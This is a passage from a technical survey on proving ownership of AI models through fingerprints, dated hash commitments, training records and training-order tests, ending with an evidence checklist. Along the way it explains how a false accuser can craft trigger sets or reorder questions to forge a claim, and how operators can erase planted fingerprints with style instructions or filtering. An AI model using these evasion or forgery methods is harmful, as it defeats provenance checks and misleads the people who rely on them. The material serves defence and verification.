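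| Which came first? | Nothing, if the score is symmetric | Dated hashes, release dates |
| Do both descend from a third model? | Whether both match a likely ancestor | Each developer's account of its starting weights |
| Who made the ancestor? | Whether it has the owner's planted responses or traces of the owner's training order | Training records |
| Did the licence allow the use? | Nothing | The licence and the facts of the use |

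Most similarity scores are symmetric, so A matches B as well as B matches A. They can also be very high for two models that share only a parent. Vicuna-7B has a cosine of 0.9985 with its parent, Llama-2-7B. If another developer changes Llama-2-7B by the same amount in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the two fine-tuned models is 0.9985², or 0.997, and Vicuna's developers might mistake the other model for a copy of theirs. Subtracting Llama-2's weights from both models and comparing only the changes, as with merged models, would prevent this.

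If the changes do match, distance from the base doesn't show which model came first. The closer model may be the earlier one, or someone may have made it later by averaging the other model with the base.

More than one party can have a true claim to the same model. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a case in which one party publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the result. The first two can both find their fingerprints in the last model. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling this by checking the earliest public version. If the second party's model already contains the first party's fingerprint, the first party had the model earlier. This works for published models, but not if a thief releases a stolen model before its owner does.

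Even a proven copy may be legal. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that Meta's terms require products using Llama 3 to carry the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3". A product therefore doesn't breach the terms just because its model matches Llama 3, but it could if it lacks the notice.

### How a false owner can exploit a test

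Many ownership tests use a trigger set, a list of inputs with unusual expected answers. A judge gives the inputs to the suspect model and counts how often it produces those answers. Only the owner's model and its copies should give them, but a dishonest accuser can look for inputs that make almost any model produce the expected answers.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed how well this works on image classifiers. They trained a classifier of their own and two to ten others, then slightly altered 100 images until these models tended to give wrong labels. Images that fool several classifiers often fool others too. Making this trigger set took less than 20 minutes once the models were trained.

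They tried such sets on six ownership tests, with independently trained models as the suspects. When the threshold was halfway between the typical scores of independent models and copies, the false claims passed all six tests. One suspect was Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. The researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. It gave the accuser's wrong answer for 68% of the images, above the strictest threshold among the five tests that count answers, which was 55.5%.

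The experiments did not include language models, but the *HuRef* token search described earlier uses the same freedom to choose inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) also finds that existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to accusers who register fraudulent test samples.

An accuser who can still change the trigger set after seeing the suspect model has an even easier task, because they can query it and craft inputs that get the chosen answers only from that model and the accuser's own. Testing other independent models would then reveal nothing wrong. If the accuser has to fix the trigger set before the suspect exists, the inputs must work on models in general, and a judge can expose them by trying them on a few independent models. This is why evidence must be dated before the dispute and also tested against control models.

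Liu and colleagues also suggest letting the judge generate the trigger set. This can wait until there is a dispute if the fingerprint is intrinsic, but a planted fingerprint requires the judge to take part before release, because the owner must train the model on the chosen inputs. Developers can also train their models to resist altered images. In one experiment, this cut the false accuser's success rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered accuracy by three percentage points and made training take at least three times as long.

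### Dated hashes

An owner can fix evidence in advance without revealing it by publishing a commitment, a hash of everything the later claim will rely on:

$$c=H\big(\text{owner}\,\Vert\,H(\text{weights})\,\Vert\,H(\text{probe set})\,\Vert\,\text{method and threshold}\,\Vert\,r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, $\Vert$ joins the items together, and $r$ is a long random number that stops others from confirming a guess at the contents. The owner posts $c$ somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a public timestamping service. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the items and $r$, and the judge recomputes the hash.

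This resolves the conflict between public and secret probe sets discussed under activation fingerprints, because the list stays secret but the accuser can no longer change it.

A dated hash proves that somebody had the file on that date, but not that they made it, because a thief can hash a stolen file too. If the owner never published a hash, the thief's may be the earliest. Publishing dated hashes of checkpoints throughout training, before there is a finished model to steal, therefore helps the owner. A thief who takes only the final weights has no earlier checkpoints to show and would have to forge them.

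An accuser could also register many commitments and reveal only the one that happens to work. The judge should therefore ask how many commitments the accuser registered and count the unopened ones as attempts, as in a search through many models.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment, so owners of older models may have to rely on release dates and internal records.

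### Training records

Dated checkpoints are more convincing if someone can verify that training leads from one to the next. Proof-of-learning is an early scheme for this. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints, a list of the data used to reach each one, and other information such as the optimizer's state. A verifier repeats some of the training and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

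Liu and colleagues note that the scheme applies only if the suspect is identical to the recorded model, so a thief can escape it with small changes. They also note that it can't stop a thief willing to spend as much on forging a record as the original training cost. Other researchers later forged records for less.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stricter version called proof-of-training-data. It was mainly meant to let regulators and customers check what a model had learned from, but it can also support an ownership claim. The verifier receives the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, then runs four kinds of check.

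1. **Starting point and data order.** The developer must derive the seed from the data, using

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\Vert\,H(d_2)\,\Vert\cdots\Vert\,H(d_a)\,\Vert\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the training texts and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number chosen by the developer. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the texts. Without this rule, a forger could present the stolen model itself as the "random" starting point. With it, changing one character of one text changes all the starting weights and the whole order.

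2. **Memorization.** For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the verifier computes

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen texts}-\text{loss on }d$$

If the model's loss on unseen texts is 3.20 and its loss on $d$ falls from 3.15 to 3.05 when it trains on $d$, then $M$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15. On average, $M$ peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has seen a text and then slowly declines, but an invented checkpoint has no such peak.

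3. **Size of the weight changes.** An unusually large jump between checkpoints suggests that the developer joined two training runs together or trained on undeclared data.

4. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints, especially suspicious ones, and allows for small differences due to hardware.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on Pythia checkpoints. When they joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped and the model's memorization of earlier texts ended abruptly. When they hid the jump by averaging the weights in small steps, the invented checkpoints lacked the memorization peaks. Undeclared data was harder to find, because the verifier can't check whether a model has memorized a text that nobody has declared. The memorization check missed an extra 5% of computer code in a single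 segment, but the weight changes and retraining revealed it.

The hash and memorization checks take only 1.3% as much compute as the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the texts. Retraining takes additional compute and needs similar hardware. Choi and colleagues call the checks heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure. The method can miss small additions to the data or a backdoor inserted through a slight change to the weights. The rule for the seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance, so the method can cover only part of the training of many current models.

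The verifier also sees the developer's data and weights, which few companies would willingly give an outsider. To address this, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only hashes at first and running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that can't communicate with the outside world.

Donaghy and colleagues' 2026 OPEN-1B records are exactly repeatable, so checking them doesn't require an allowance for hardware differences. A forger might exploit such an allowance, but removing it made training much slower. The logs and checkpoints that Upstage showed in the Solar dispute are less formal evidence of the same kind.

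An ownership claim normally needs both a training record, which shows where the owner's model came from, and a fingerprint, which connects that model to the suspect model.

### Testing a suspect against the training order

A model's memory of its training texts can also link it to a suspect model. Because a model gradually forgets, it tends to assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in its training than to those from early on, and its fine-tuned versions keep this pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this effect to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain visible under the new.

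Their test takes a random sample of the owner's training texts and measures how probable each one is according to the suspect model. It computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the steps at which the texts appeared in the owner's training run. Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, so the test can also divide each probability by the one an independent reference model assigns to the same text. This made the test more sensitive and reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

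The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use very many texts. For a weak correlation $\rho$ across $n$ texts, the test statistic is approximately $\rho\sqrt n$. With $\rho=0.01$, 10,000 texts give a value of 1, which could easily occur by chance (p ≈ 0.16). A million texts give a value of 10, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. All but six had p-values of at most $10^{-8}$. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results, whose losses were 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original. Even after training on another 544 billion tokens, an OLMo model still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$, although the test needed 64 million tokens of queries.

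In the same test, the "deduplicated" Pythia-2.8B model matched the order of the standard dataset, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, so its documentation is probably wrong. This mismatch may be connected with the upload faults described earlier.

The result ties the suspect to one particular training run, so it indicates which model came from which, unlike a symmetric similarity score. It doesn't show who carried out that run. Pythia's training order is public, so anyone can get a match with it. Distillation could also produce a low p-value, since a student model depends on its teacher's training even if it shares none of the weights.

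The p-values are exact only if the training order was random and the owner hasn't changed it since. A false owner could measure how predictable a million texts are to the suspect model, sort them by the result, and present the sorted list as a training order, which would give a perfect correlation. To rule this out, the owner has to publish a hash of the order before the suspect model appears, or derive the order from the data as Choi and colleagues require. An owner who doesn't want to reveal all the data can let an outsider run the test on a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles.

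With query access, the test works best if the service reports the probability of each token, but a rough estimate from a single query can be enough. When only text is available, one version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained ones. For a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied a lot and these p-values are approximate.

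### When only query access exists: planted fingerprints

An owner who expects a suspect model to be offered only through a closed service can plant a fingerprint before releasing their own model. The Chain & Hash method of Russinovich and colleagues uses ten secret questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, a hash of that question, the full set of questions and the list of replies determines the assigned reply. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give these replies. Because the hash determines the replies, an owner can't record a suspect model's answers and present them as a fingerprint.

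The owner has a match if the suspect gives the right reply to at least two of the ten questions. Models without the fingerprint gave the right reply less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, the chance of a false match is

$$1-0.999^{10}-10\times0.001\times0.999^{9}\approx0.000045$$

This calculation assumes that the accuser chose the questions honestly. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery is infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten replies is $(1/256)^{10}$, but a claim needs only two matches. An accuser could collect ten questions that the suspect already answers with replies from the list, then keep reordering them. If the hash depends on the order, each new order assigns new replies, with about a 1 in 1,500 chance that at least two match the suspect's. A laptop could find such an order almost instantly. A commitment made before the suspect's release would prevent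 this.

The planted replies survived most changes to the model. Storing the weights in 8 bits hardly affected them, and after fine-tuning, the owner usually needed only a few attempts to get two correct replies, although the worst case took 270. An operator's style instructions, such as telling the model to talk like a pirate, are a bigger problem because they can erase a fingerprint completely unless the owner included such instructions when planting it. With that preparation, questions made of random tokens worked more than 99% of the time, and natural-sounding questions worked 83% of the time on average.

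Rewording the model's answers left only two of the ten replies intact, the minimum for a match. If every question had a 20% chance of success, a set of ten would pass only 62% of the time.

Showing a planted question to a judge may also reveal it to the operator, who can then block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assume that each question works only once, and plant as many as possible (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). They choose replies that are sensible but uncommon, such as "Deutsch" instead of "German" for the official language of Germany. Such replies change the model less than random ones do, and the team planted 24,576 of them in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality.

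Independent models are more likely to give a sensible reply than a random one, so more questions are needed. If the owner picks each reply at random from $k$ candidates, asks $M$ questions and claims the model after more than $m$ matches, the false-match rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac Mk\Big)^2\right)$$

With $k=3$, a threshold of six matches in ten gives a bound of 0.24, which is too high to be useful, while a threshold of 60 in 100 gives a bound of less than one in a million.

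*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority picks a secret key, which determines the weights of a small encoder. The encoder turns ordinary text, such as a news item, into an unreadable code, and the owner fine-tunes the model to recover the text from the code. In a dispute, the judge sends the suspect model a newly encoded text and measures how similar the answer is to the original text. The answer doesn't have to match exactly, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the changes the model's operator might make to it.

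Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models, including after fine-tuning and after attempts to make the model forget a disclosed example. Keys that were wrong by a single character never worked. However, the planting lowered scores on a set of language tests. Mistral-7B fell from 64% to 55%, and the three other models listed lost one to three points.

The secrecy is also limited, because the experiments use a linear encoder, and anyone with enough pairs of codes and texts can in principle work out a linear function. The judge should therefore reveal as few pairs as possible. An operator could also block the test by refusing input that doesn't look like ordinary text. And everyone has to trust the judge and the registration authority, who hold the secrets.

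### Searching for a fingerprint in a released model

The owner of a model that is already public can't plant a fingerprint in it, but can search for prompts to which it responds distinctively. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called LLMPrint. It picks random pairs of tokens and, for each pair, searches for a string of text that makes the model slightly prefer one token to the other. In the prompt, the string comes after the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary".

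If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the model's scores for the two tokens, the search minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|$$

where $\sigma(z^+-z^-)$ is the probability of the preferred token when only these two are considered. The first term rewards a clear preference and the second penalizes a large one. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, the minimum is at a probability of $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.3$ would give a 70:30 preference. A slight preference is less likely to appear in unrelated models. A further term makes other tokens unlikely, which helps the preference survive fine-tuning.

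The judge then checks how many of these preferences the suspect model shares, using token probabilities if the service reports them and repeated queries if not. The threshold for a match is based on models known to be unrelated. Hu and colleagues tested five base models and 693 fine-tuned or quantized versions. They report high detection rates with almost no false matches, and most of the missed versions had lost much of their general ability.

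The owner needs the original model's full weights to run the search, but only query access to the suspect. LLMPrint also relies on the operator passing the prompts to the model unchanged. An accuser could search for prompts that also work on an unrelated suspect, so it would be safer for a judge to draw the token pairs and run the search.

### What adversarial evaluations found

Methods that survive ordinary fine-tuning often fail when the operator actively interferes. Russinovich and colleagues tested an earlier planted fingerprint that worked well under normal conditions, but its success rate fell below 4% when they merely told the model to be courteous. Similar instructions reduced the success rate of Nasery and colleagues' method from 100% to below 10%. A different training option raised this to about 90%, but the model then followed its instructions less reliably. Xiong and colleagues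 found that some attacks reduced the success rates of two older methods to 0%.

In each of these comparisons, the researchers chose the attacks, and their own method did best. Tests by people with no stake in the method would be more informative.

A closed service's failure to match is weak evidence of independence, because its operator could be filtering or rewording the answers. A match on a test fixed in advance is much stronger evidence of a shared origin, since such changes are unlikely to create one.

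### Legal weight

None of these papers cites a court ruling or official guidance on using model fingerprints as evidence. The "judge" in their protocols is an assumed neutral party, not a real court. Xiong and colleagues mention a lawsuit Tesla filed over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, but only to explain why owners might need such a method.

The Korean government's review of its national AI project is the closest official example. But it applied the rules of a funding competition, so we can infer little from it about how a court would treat a p-value in an ownership dispute.

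### Evidence checklist for an ownership report

1. State exactly what the owner claims: shared weights, descent from a particular model, or breach of a particular licence term. Give separate evidence for each.
2. List the hash, source and download date of every file compared. For a closed service, record the dates, settings, questions and complete answers.
3. Include all commitments made before the dispute, with proof of their dates, and say how many others the owner registered.
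4. Say who chose the probe set, trigger set or secret questions, and when.
5. Give the code, the layers compared and the threshold, and show that the owner fixed them before seeing the result.
6. Report scores for independent models of similar design and for known derivatives with a similar amount of further training. Run any trigger set on the independent models too.
7. Correct p-values for the number of models and methods tried. If the error rate is an estimate, say how many separately trained base models it comes from.
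8. Compare both models with likely common ancestors, and check whether they could have started from the same seed.
9. Provide training records for the owner's model, including early checkpoints and the data order, and say which parts an outsider has reproduced.
10. Attach the licence that applied when the suspect's developer obtained the model.
11. Report tests that found no match, and say whether distillation or shared training data could explain the ones that did.
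12. Give the other side enough material to repeat the tests, through a neutral party if the weights or data are confidential.
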